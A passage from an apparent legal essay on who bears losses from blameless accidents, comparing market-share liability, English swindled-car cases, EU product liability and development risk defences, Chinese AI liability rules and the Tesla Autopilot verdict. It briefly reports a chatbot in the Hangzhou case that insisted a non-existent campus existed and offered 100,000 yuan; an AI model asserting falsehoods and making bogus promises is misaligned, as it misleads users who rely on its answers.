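Market-share liability resembles loss sharing, but it addresses cases where the victim cannot identify which company caused the harm. Judith Sindell developed a bladder tumour and other growths that she attributed to DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue makers that together had sold a substantial share of the DES in question. Each would owe a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

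Suppose a hundred women each lose $100,000 and one company made a fifth of the pills. It pays each woman $20,000, or $2 million in total. If its pills injured twenty of the women, it would have owed the same amount with perfect records. Dividing the loss this way corrects for missing evidence about who caused which injury. The Chongqing court did much the same in the ashtray case, but it had no sales figures and divided the loss equally.

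The case had not reached trial, so the court had to assume that Sindell's allegations were true and that the makers of DES were at fault. She alleged that they knew or should have known the drug could cause cancer, failed to test it and ignored an official requirement to sell it only as an experimental drug. The judges' main reason for shifting the burden of proof was that negligent companies should bear the loss rather than an innocent patient. Three dissenters objected that a company could have to pay even though it had most likely played no part in the injury.

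If the woman could not tell which of five companies' robots had hit her, a court might use the companies' market shares to make up for the missing evidence. Market shares would not help her here, because everyone knows whose robot it was and the difficulty is that its owner did nothing wrong.

### Lord Justice Devlin's proposal

The clearest proposal in English law to split a loss between innocent people came from a dispute over a second-hand car. A man calling himself Hutchinson agreed a price with the car's joint owners, but they called off the deal when he tried to pay by cheque. He then said he was P. G. M. Hutchinson, a businessman with an address in Caterham. One of the owners found that name and address in the telephone directory at the post office, and they accepted the cheque. It bounced, and the real Mr Hutchinson had nothing to do with the sale. By the time the owners traced the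 car, the swindler had sold it to a Mr Little, who bought it in good faith.

Koh (1961), in *Mistake of Identity in Contract*, explains that the Court of Appeal in *Ingram v Little* (1960) had to decide whom the car's owners had meant to deal with. If it was the man in the room, their contract was valid until they cancelled it, and Mr Little could keep the car. If it was only the real Hutchinson, there had never been a contract, and Mr Little had to return the car or pay for it. Two of the three judges decided there had never been a contract.

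Lord Justice Devlin dissented. The owners had believed that the man in front of them and the man in the directory were the same person, so Devlin saw no sense in asking which of the two they had meant. More fundamentally, he could not see why Mr Little's liability should depend on a conversation he took no part in. Devlin wanted courts to divide the loss as justice required. A careless party would bear all or most of it, but "if it be pure misfortune, the loss should be borne equally". On a car worth £700, the owners and Mr Little would have lost £350 each. Lord Justice Pearce, who was in the majority, also regretted that the court had no power to impose fairer terms.

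The Law Reform Committee, an official body that advised on changes to English law, rejected the idea in its Twelfth Report in 1966. Tettenborn (2018), in *Transfer of Chattels by Non-Owners*, describes the rejection as fairly summary and says one reason was that stolen or swindled goods often pass through several hands. If a swindler sells to a dealer and the dealer sells to a private buyer, a court that divides the loss by fault has to decide whether the dealer's carelessness counts against the private buyer, and by how much.

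In 1971, after the Court of Appeal in *Lewis v Averay* let the buyer keep the car on nearly the same facts, a member of parliament asked whether the government would let courts apportion such losses. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates, the Attorney-General replied that the committee had found this "not practicable" and that he had no plans to change the law. In the House of Lords case *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), Lord Nicholls objected that the whole loss still fell on one innocent party or the other according to an unconvincing distinction. He was in the minority, and Mr Hudson, who had bought a car from a swindler, bore the loss.

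The owners of the *Longchamp* and her cargo were also innocent victims of the same criminals, and they shared the cost as a matter of routine. That suggests the obstacle to sharing losses on land is practical. The parties to a voyage are known from the start, their property has a stated value, and specialists called average adjusters calculate each party's share. English judges will also divide a loss on land when similar figures are available. In *Commerzbank Aktiengesellschaft v IMB Morgan Plc & Ors* (2004), several fraud victims had claims on money mixed in one bank account, and the High Court divided it in proportion to what each had put in.

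### Should the woman and the company split the loss?

Devlin argues that if neither party did anything wrong, neither deserves the loss more than the other, so each should take half. This works well for the car owners and Mr Little, who had all been deceived by the same man. The woman and the company are less alike, because the company's robot was earning it money when it broke her hip, and she was only walking. Someone who gives that difference a lot of weight will want the company to pay everything, while someone who agrees with Holmes will want a stronger reason than bad luck before moving the loss at all. An even split follows only if these considerations balance, and nobody has shown that they do.

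Hardship is a better argument for splitting losses. Most people would find one loss of $100,000 more than twice as bad as a loss of $50,000, because the second $50,000 comes out of money they need more. Splitting a loss between two people of modest means therefore reduces the total harm, and acts as crude insurance for people who had none. In the robot case, however, this argument supports moving the whole loss to the company, which can spread the $100,000 over its deliveries and would hardly notice it. The California majority made this argument about drug makers, who can insure and add the premium to their prices. Justice Richardson replied in dissent that wealth is a poor guide to fault and that the argument leads to one law for rich defendants and another for poor ones. He also doubted that the smaller drug firms could afford the premiums, a worry that would apply to a start-up with forty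 robots. The case for moving the loss is also weaker if the woman is well covered by health and disability insurance.

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré offered a different reason in *Responsibility and Luck* (1988). People who act take the credit when things turn out well, even if luck helped, so they should accept the cost when things turn out badly. He thought this was fair to anyone who can expect to gain more than they lose over time. A company that collects a fee for each of its many uneventful deliveries fits that description well. But this argument also supports σ = 1. It would support a split only if the woman, too, was betting on the outcome when she went for a walk, and that seems strained.

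Tettenborn's main practical objection to case-by-case division is that it makes results unpredictable and turns each dispute into an argument about relative blame. The present law on swindled cars is also unpredictable, since *Ingram* and *Lewis* were decided in opposite ways. The objection is stronger in the robot case, because a court would first have to establish that the company took due care, as it does now, and then hear a second argument about the size of the share. That second argument can go badly, as in *Gamerco*, where the judge had to guess at one side's losses before he could consider dividing them.

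Sharing could also make some disputes cheaper. Under a negligence rule, the woman gains $100,000 by proving carelessness. If she is sure to get half regardless, proving it gains her only $50,000, so both sides have less reason to pay experts to argue over the logs. But people who would never have sued, because they had no hope of proving fault, would now have a claim worth bringing. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many accidents are blameless and how often the parties settle. Fixing the share in advance would help either way, because the parties would then have only fault to argue about.

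The hardest problem is choosing the fraction. General average divides losses by the value of the property at risk, the bank account could be divided by each victim's deposits, and the DES cases used sales figures. The swerve case has no comparable measure. Dividing by benefit would put the whole loss on the company, which earned a delivery fee while the woman gained nothing. Dividing by wealth would have nearly the same effect and would run into Richardson's objection. Dividing by causal contribution fails because the accident needed both the robot and the pedestrian, and nobody can measure how much each contributed. Equal shares are less neutral than they seem, because the woman's share would depend on how many firms were involved. She would bear $25,000 if three careful firms had separately built the robot, written its software and run it, but $50,000 for the same broken hip if one careful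 firm had done all three jobs.

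## Who pays for a danger that nobody could have discovered?

Courts outside China usually put the whole loss on one side. When nobody knew about the danger, their choice of side often depends on whether anybody could have known. A foreseeability requirement can protect a careless defendant and can even limit strict liability. New Jersey's highest court took opposite positions within two years on liability for undiscoverable dangers in products, and the European Union lets its member states differ on the issue.

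### Furnace oil and cleaning solvent

In October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into Sydney Harbour while the ship was refuelling. The oil drifted to a wharf where a ship-repair firm, Morts Dock, was welding. The firm's manager stopped the work, made enquiries, concluded that the oil was safe and told his men to resume. About two days later, molten metal apparently ignited some floating cotton waste, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

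The case went to the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia. An older English decision would have made the operators pay for the fire because their carelessness had directly caused it. In *Overseas Tankship v Morts Dock* (1961), the judges replaced that rule with the foreseeability test, which covered oil fouling the slipways but not the fire.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won. They persuaded the trial judge that a ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible, though very unlikely. Morts Dock had good reason not to argue this, because if a fire was foreseeable, its own welders had been careless too. In 1966, Lord Reid held that a reasonable person needs a good reason to ignore even a small risk, such as the expense of removing it, and the crew could have stopped the leak at no expense.

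The first decision adds little to the robot company's defence, since hitting a pedestrian is a foreseeable kind of harm. The second decision could hurt a real company in its position, which would know that its vision software occasionally misreads a scene. The rarity of the error does not excuse the company if driving more slowly after dark would be almost no burden.

English law has made foreseeability relevant even to strict liability. Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), people who keep something dangerous on their land must pay if it escapes and does damage, however careful they were. A tannery near Cambridge, Eastern Counties Leather, used a solvent to degrease pelts, and for years workers spilled small amounts on the concrete floor. The solvent seeped into the chalk below and travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that supplied drinking water. New European standards for drinking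 water later forced the water company to abandon the borehole and spend about £1 million on another source.

In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993) the House of Lords held that the tannery owed nothing. Lord Goff accepted that it could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care, but only if the type of damage was foreseeable. At the time of the spills, a sensible supervisor would have expected the solvent to evaporate or, at worst, its fumes to make somebody ill. He thought any extension of strict liability for hazardous activities should come from Parliament, because a statute can define the activities precisely.

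So a defendant under this rule pays for accidents that care could not prevent, while the victim bears the loss from harm of a kind that nobody foresaw. *Rylands* would not help the woman, because it covers only escapes from land and excludes personal injury. But if a statute applied the same rule to delivery robots, she would recover her whole $100,000 however careful the company had been, because a collision is a foreseeable type of harm even if the cause of this one was not foreseeable.

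### Asbestos, tetracycline and the duty to warn

American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products in the 1960s, and then had to decide whether that liability covered defects nobody could have known about. *Innovators in the Crossfire* (Ann, 1995) cites an early Illinois decision, *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), on a blood transfusion that carried a hepatitis virus no test could then detect. The court held the hospital strictly liable, because excusing it would "signal a return to a negligence theory". The state legislature later overrode the decision.

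The Supreme Court of New Jersey applied similar reasoning to warnings in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers with asbestos-related diseases, and the families of some who had died, argued that asbestos products had been defective because they carried no warning. The manufacturers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The court rejected this defence, even assuming it was true. It reasoned that manufacturers could insure and spread the cost through their prices, and that liability for undiscovered dangers would encourage safety research. The judges also did not want juries to spend weeks on what scientists could have found out decades earlier, which depends partly on how much the industry had chosen to spend on research.

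Ann notes that the decision drew harsh criticism and that the court never explained what the manufacturers should have done to avoid the harm. This omission weakens a claim based on a missing warning, since nobody can warn of a danger that nobody knows about. It is not an objection to strict liability in general, which applies whether or not the defendant could have done anything.

Two years later the same court largely changed its mind. Carol Feldman's teeth had turned grey after she took Declomycin, a tetracycline antibiotic, as a small child in the early 1960s. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the judges held that a drug maker's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known when it sold the drug. They held the maker to the standard of an expert in the field and required it to prove that knowledge of the danger had not been available, because it was in the best position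 to know. Once it learned of a danger, it had to warn as soon as reasonably feasible. The court did not overrule *Beshada*, but limited it to the circumstances of that case.

Other states mostly moved in the same direction. The California Supreme Court limited the duty to warn to dangers that were known or knowable at the time, for prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), another case about DES, and for asbestos in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Massachusetts had presumed that manufacturers knew of every danger in their products, but abandoned that presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The manufacturer still lost because the jury had evidence that the company knew of the risks.

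Under *Beshada*'s reasoning, the robot company would pay $100,000. Under *Feldman*, it would owe nothing for failing to warn if it could prove that the danger was undiscoverable. A warning would not have helped a passing pedestrian much, so the woman would have a better case if she claimed that the robot itself was defective. American law still imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, where a particular unit departs from its intended design. Although her lawyer could argue that nobody designs a robot to drive into people, a court would probably treat her claim as one about design, because every robot in the fleet runs the same software and this one ran it exactly as the company had built it. Courts in many states would then consider whether the risk was foreseeable and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it.

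### A journal in Manchuria

In 1985, the European Community adopted its first product liability directive, which required member states to make producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It allowed a development risk defence, under which a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states could leave the defence out. Ann counted only Spain and Luxembourg as having done so, while ten others had kept it. Germany kept it too, but had stricter statutes for a few fields such as medicines and genetic engineering.

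The United Kingdom wrote the defence into its statute in words that seemed more generous to industry. A producer escaped liability unless producers of similar goods "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission thought this turned strict liability back into negligence, and sued. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997, case C-300/95) the European Court of Justice dismissed the action, because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the statute that way. But the court interpreted the defence narrowly. A producer has to show that even the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation could not have revealed the defect, whatever was normal in its industry.

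Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a journal that never leaves the region. A European producer could not have been expected to read it. But he thought a single scientist's warning could be enough to defeat the defence, even if most colleagues disagreed. This makes the defence harder for AI companies to use, because researchers publish many papers on the failures of trained systems, mostly in English and free to read online.

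Companies hold much of the remaining knowledge. Faure and colleagues quote the economists Finsinger and Simon, who observed that firms are usually the first to collect hints, and later evidence, of a development risk. A rival's unpublished test results are presumably as inaccessible to a company as the Manchurian journal, but the company could hardly claim that its own logs were inaccessible.

### Infected blood

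Sometimes a producer knows that a few of its products are dangerous but cannot tell which. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), more than a hundred people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued the English blood service. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for much of the relevant period no test could pick out the infected bags. The authority argued that the defect in any particular bag had been undiscoverable.

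Mr Justice Burton held that the infected bags were defective because the public had a right to expect clean blood and nobody had told it otherwise. He considered it irrelevant that the infection was unavoidable. He also rejected the development risk defence because, in his view, it covers only unknown dangers, and a producer that knows some of its products carry a defect supplies them at its own risk.

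Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995 for a mineral water bottle that exploded. The industry knew about hairline cracks in reused glass, even if inspection could not find every one. An Amsterdam court disagreed in 1999, accepting the defence for donated blood infected with HIV too recently for any test to detect it. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), England's High Court also departed from Burton's view that avoidability is irrelevant, and was willing to consider it when deciding whether an artificial hip was defective. Burton's treatment of the defence is more important for AI, because developers also know that their systems will sometimes fail but not where.

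### The directive that applies from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive only for products that reach the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws.

Germany's parliament passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026 and the government promulgated it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The insurers' association GDV, in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, welcomed the draft for adding nothing to what EU law required, although it thought the directive shifted the balance too far against manufacturers. The directive lets member states exclude the development risk defence but does not require them to, so a law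 that adds nothing to the directive would leave the defence available for software. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and Januschewsky reports that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself create claims against a private company. If a new robot injured somebody in Vienna before Austria acted, the court would have to start from the existing Austrian statute of 1988.

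The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles an old argument about whether software is a product. Article 4 of the text that went to its final vote lists it as one. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in reading the articles, include AI systems and software used over the internet but exclude information as such. A court may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong medical answer is a product defect or merely bad information.

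Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as when a software agent empties someone's bank account.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. According to one recital, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Under another, a company cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, so a notice on the robot that it may behave unpredictably would not protect the company.

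Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left them. Article 11 removes that defence if the cause is software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. If a system's own learning changes it so much that it poses a new or greater hazard, it counts as a new product under the recitals, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

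The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding, an example from the recitals. In technically complex cases, a claimant who faces excessive difficulties may only have to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is one source of such complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works to qualify. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

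### The woman's claim under the new rules

Suppose the company puts its robots on the streets of a German city in January 2027. Although it sells no robots, it counts as a manufacturer because the European Union's definition includes firms that make products for their own use. A robot driving into a woman on an ordinary pavement is about as obvious a malfunction as a bottle exploding, so the court would probably presume a defect. The company could not defend itself by blaming a later software change, because it controls the updates, or by showing that it had tested the robots carefully.

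The article that stops companies from blaming later software changes does not remove the development risk defence, so software makers can still use it. Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on whether the defect could have been discovered when the product went into circulation. The new text also refers to the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control, and its recital on the defence mentions only that period. If a university laboratory publishes a paper in March 2028 on how vision software misreads signs reflected in wet paving, and the robot hits the woman in June, the company will probably lose the defence even though nobody knew of the problem at launch. For the same reason, it could not use the defence for a second accident once engineers had traced the cause of the first.

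The injurer's share of the loss, σ, is therefore 0 if the defence succeeds and 1 if it fails. A court may reduce the company's liability on account of the victim only if she was at fault. The directive solves one problem with equal shares, under which the woman's portion would depend on how many firms were involved. If separate firms had made the robot and a defective software component in it, she could claim her whole loss from either and leave them to settle it between themselves. The directive also permits member states to compensate victims through a fund when nobody is liable, "preferably not funded by public revenue". A state could use such a fund to pay people whose claims fail because of the development risk defence.

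Member states may also remove the defence, though less freely than before. A state that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, proportionate, and justified by a public interest such as safety or health, and the state normally has to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Delivery robots might well qualify. AI as a whole would be harder to justify as a category because it includes products as different as surgical robots and spelling checkers.

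### Is unpredictability itself a known danger?

The answer depends on whether a court accepts the company's narrow description of the defect (this particular swerve) or the woman's broad one (a known tendency of vision software to mistake occupied space for empty space). The broad description would rule out the defence in every case. In the earlier example of a fleet with 370 rare situations missing from its records, the narrow description would in principle let the company plead the defence 370 times, once when each situation first causes an accident.

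*A v National Blood Authority* favours the woman, because the blood service also knew that this kind of failure would happen but could not identify the individual cases. The situations differ in that some bags of blood were infected and others clean, whereas the robots are all identical and the uncertainty is about which street scene they will misread. That difference does not seem to help the company, which knew that misreadings would happen and chose to send the robots out, just as the blood service chose to go on supplying blood.

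She has a second argument that does not depend on the description. The defence requires that the defect could not be discovered, with no reference to cost. Simulation software can already reproduce wet paving, low light and a moving sign. The robot case assumes only that no research worth its cost would have revealed the swerve, which is enough to show that the company was not negligent. That may not be enough for this defence, because the means of finding the defect existed and nobody happened to try that combination. A court might still interpret the defence as requiring only reasonable efforts to discover the defect. Otherwise almost no software failure that a test can reproduce would qualify, and the legislators chose not to exclude software from the defence.

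The company's best reply is that everybody also knows new medicines sometimes have unknown side effects. If such general knowledge counted as knowledge of the defect, the defence would not cover medicines or any other product it was meant for. So the known danger has to be more specific than "something may go wrong".

The blood case suggests how specific that knowledge must be. Doctors knew what the failure was (infected blood), what harm it did (hepatitis), and that it would keep happening. The same is true of vision software that overlooks a pedestrian, so the swerve looks like a new instance of a known danger, and the company should probably lose. In 2013, by contrast, researchers demonstrated a new type of failure, in which changes too small for people to notice made a neural network misidentify an image. The development risk defence might have protected a company whose product failed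 in this way a few years earlier, but it would not today.

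## What do courts and lawmakers do now when an AI system causes harm without fault?

China has the clearest official policy on this question. On 7 September 2026 its Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* ("Opinions on the lawful adjudication of disputes involving AI"), 24 articles on how judges should apply existing statutes to AI. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a person harmed by an AI system has to show that somebody was at fault. If a chatbot company took due care, its share of the loss, σ, is therefore 0. Victims of self-driving cars are usually better off, because in China, Britain and Germany they can often recover compensation from the vehicle's owner or insurer without showing that anyone was careless.

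### Fault as China's default

Under Article 3 of the opinions, judges apply the ordinary fault rule in the Civil Code unless a statute clearly calls for strict liability or requires the defendant to prove it took care. To decide whether and how seriously a party was at fault, they weigh the system's setting and autonomy, the transparency of the technology, and the size and reach of the risk. They also consider what precautions developers and providers took and what was technically possible. When someone uses AI to infringe another's rights, judges consider how well that person could foresee and control the harm.

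Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* describes foresight and control as a test for all the parties, but the Chinese wording ties it to users. The difference could matter to the robot company. If a court looks mainly at the company's precautions, the company cannot win just by proving that nobody could have foreseen the swerve, because the court can still ask whether a lower speed was possible. Article 3 also leaves unclear whether a system's autonomy counts for or against its maker. The maker of a highly autonomous system has less control over each action, which might excuse the maker, but it chose to release such a system, which might call for more care.

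Zhao reports that the court justified the default by saying heavy liability could discourage innovation while the technology and the industry are still young. The opinions are a policy document, so they create no new law, but Chinese judges can be expected to follow them.

The committee of senior judges that reviewed the draft insisted that firms cannot take the profit without the responsibility, according to *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology is not an exemption card"; People's Court Daily, 2026), an article in the courts' own newspaper. The committee was referring to providers that ignore obvious infringements. For less obvious infringements, Article 7 of the opinions relies on notice. Suppose a chatbot invents a criminal record for a teacher. Once she sends preliminary evidence and proof of her identity, the provider knows about the failure and has to stop generating the claim or pay for the harm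 that follows. For harm she suffered earlier, she would normally have to prove fault in some other way.

The court could have chosen strict liability for high-risk uses of AI but did not. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules"), explains that high-risk medical and financial services stay under the fault rule, with a higher duty of care. It is hard to say how much higher. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* ("Using the courts to fasten AI's seat belt"), supports the opinions but thinks the standard for judging fault needs more work before judges can apply it easily.

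### The campus that did not exist

The Hangzhou Internet Court had already applied the fault rule to a chatbot. Its decision, which it publicised on 29 December 2025, was China's first in a lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. The full judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), but the court's summary and press accounts describe the reasoning in some detail.

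A Mr Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When he corrected it, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he pasted in the university's own admissions information, it said it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company behind the chatbot there for 9,999 yuan.

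The judges first considered the promise of compensation. An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not make a binding promise of its own or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer, and had never indicated that it would be bound by whatever the model generated. The judges also did not think a user could reasonably rely on such an offer.

They then had to choose between fault and product liability. 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, lists four reasons for choosing fault. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard to inspect it against. Its text is not normally dangerous in itself. The provider can't sufficiently foresee and control what the model will generate. Strict liability might also overburden providers and hold back the industry.

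Mr Liang had suffered no injury to his body, property or reputation. He complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking the facts and pursuing his rights. The judges held that causing purely financial harm of this sort is wrongful only if the company broke a duty of care, and they set out three duties:

- The company must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, describes this in the newspaper as a duty to achieve a result, so the company is at fault if prohibited content appears.
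- It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning at the right moment when serious interests are at stake.
- It must use the measures that are normal in the industry to make answers more accurate. This is a duty to make an effort, and a wrong answer does not by itself breach it.

The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and supplies them to the model before it answers. The court found no fault. It also found no evidence that Mr Liang had lost anything or that the wrong answer had affected his decision about where to apply. It dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

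Any cost therefore stayed with Mr Liang, though the court found no proven loss. This limits what we can learn from the case about a residual loss, because his claim would have failed under strict liability too. CTILS, a technology-law publication, asks what a court would do if a hallucination contributed to a death or to serious psychological harm. The Hangzhou judges said that services such as healthcare, counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical standards, but under their approach a company that met those standards would still owe nothing.

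A court did hold the provider liable in another hallucination case, in which an AI system made up criminal charges. A People's Court Daily article mentions the case but does not explain what the provider did wrong.

### Self-driving cars in China

Chinese law treats AI with a physical body differently. Sun explains that self-driving cars come under product liability, which requires a defect but no fault. To decide whether a car is defective, courts consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has. Product liability would not guarantee the woman in the robot case her $100,000, because China's Product Quality Law contains a development risk defence much like the European one. The law also covers goods made for sale, so a company that only runs its own robots could argue that the law does not apply to it.

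Warnings protect carmakers less than they protected the chatbot company. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes a case from Huaihua, in Hunan province, in which a buyer had relied on a seller's claims about an automatic emergency braking system. The manual stated that the system only assisted the driver, but the court still found that the system was less safe than consumers could reasonably expect and posed an unreasonable danger.

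The 2026 opinions also leave ordinary traffic law in place for automated vehicles. In the discussion *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* ("As cars get smarter, who pays for the risk at the wheel?"; Legal Daily, 2026), the lawyer Tian Yongwei summarises the rules for a collision with a pedestrian. The vehicle's side pays if the pedestrian was not at fault, but it pays at most 10 per cent if the vehicle's side was not at fault.

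If neither side was at fault, both rules apply on their face. If a blameless self-driving car broke the woman's hip, she would recover $100,000 under the first rule and no more than $10,000 under the second. One way to reconcile them is to apply the 10 per cent limit only to accidents that the pedestrian caused, so that she would recover the full amount. If a court applied the limit to her, China would have a loss-sharing rule for some AI accidents, with σ at or below 0.1. That rule would also be the kind of specific provision that Article 1186 of the Civil Code requires. Either rule would cover a pavement robot only if a court counted it as a motor vehicle.

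The opinions do divide the loss in one kind of case. If a driver using an assistance system falls asleep, the system fails to sound the alarm it should have, and the car hits someone, the victim can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each pays according to its responsibility, or half if the court cannot work out the proportions. On a $100,000 loss, a court might order the driver to pay $70,000 and the manufacturer $30,000.

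This differs from sharing a loss between faultless parties, because the driver was careless and the car was defective. Product liability does not depend on fault, so the manufacturer can owe its part even if it took every reasonable precaution, but it would owe nothing without a defect. *读懂最高法新规* ("Understanding the top court's new rules"; Yicai, 2026) quotes commentary in which the drafters stress that a second defendant helps victims when the driver has no money and too little insurance. But each defendant owes only its own part, so if the driver is bankrupt and uninsured, the victim in this example collects only the manufacturer's $30,000.

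The opinions contain no such rule for fully self-driving cars. Zhang Li, a law dean in Beijing, told Yicai that such a car has no driver whose fault could be combined with the defect, though a passenger might one day have a duty to supervise.

Proving a defect depends on data that the manufacturer holds. Some driver-assistance systems have switched themselves off about a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control. The opinions allow a court to demand complete event records from manufacturers, sellers and operators. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law went to the legislature in August 2026. According to *“临危甩锅”成历史！* ("No more passing the buck at the last second"; National Business Daily, 2026), it would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations, such as running a red light, committed while a car was driving itself. The provision does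 not decide who compensates victims.

### Insurers and owners who pay first

In Britain, the victim of an accident caused by an automated vehicle can be compensated without first proving that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the vehicle's insurer to pay if the vehicle was insured and driving itself at the time. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can also limit what it owes an insured person who altered the software against the terms of the policy or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The act applies only to vehicles the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, so it would not normally cover a pavement robot.

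After paying the victim, the insurer can recover the money from anyone else who was liable to them. Suppose a self-driving car runs into the woman and the insurer pays her $100,000. If the cause was a defect that the manufacturer should have caught, the insurer can recover the full amount from the manufacturer. If the danger was undiscoverable, the manufacturer was not negligent and may use the development risk defence against the insurer, as it could have against the woman. The insurer then recovers its loss through premiums, so people who own or run such cars share the cost. The woman bears none of it, and the manufacturer may bear none either, except indirectly if insurers charge more to cover its models.

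Germany reaches a similar result by holding the vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, liable. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable when the operation of a vehicle kills or injures someone, unless the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary external event. A software failure comes from inside the vehicle, so it does not excuse the keeper. Compulsory insurance normally pays, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer on the same terms as any other claimant. The keeper's liability for death and injury is capped at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function caused the harm.

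German law long exempted vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour. In 2021 the legislature removed that exemption for vehicles with an autonomous driving function, many of which are slow shuttles. The woman in the robot case would benefit if a court counted a walking-pace delivery robot as one of these vehicles, but the category was designed for vehicles that use the road, and it is unclear whether a court would.

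Germany also has a modern rule for dividing losses between faultless parties. When two vehicles collide, section 17 of the same act divides the damage between the keepers according to the circumstances, above all how far each vehicle caused it. Courts consider what German lawyers call operating danger, the risk a moving vehicle poses even with a perfect driver. Suppose two self-driving cars misread each other's movements and collide at a junction, neither keeper is at fault, and the repairs cost €40,000 in total. If the court considers both cars equally dangerous, each keeper bears €20,000. A keeper can escape liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, but not if it resulted from a failure of the vehicle's equipment, which would probably include its software.

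Unlike most proposals for sharing losses, this rule gives a reason for both sides to contribute and a rough measure of their shares. Both contribute because both brought a dangerous machine onto the road. The rule doesn't help divide a loss between a car and a pedestrian. The woman brought no operating danger, so under German law even a blameless keeper of the car pays for her whole injury.

### A third of the blame in Florida

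American courts have divided the loss from an AI-assisted accident according to fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

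In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages in *Benavides v. Tesla* at $129 million. It found the car defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate, and assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent to Tesla, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, later refused to overturn the verdict.

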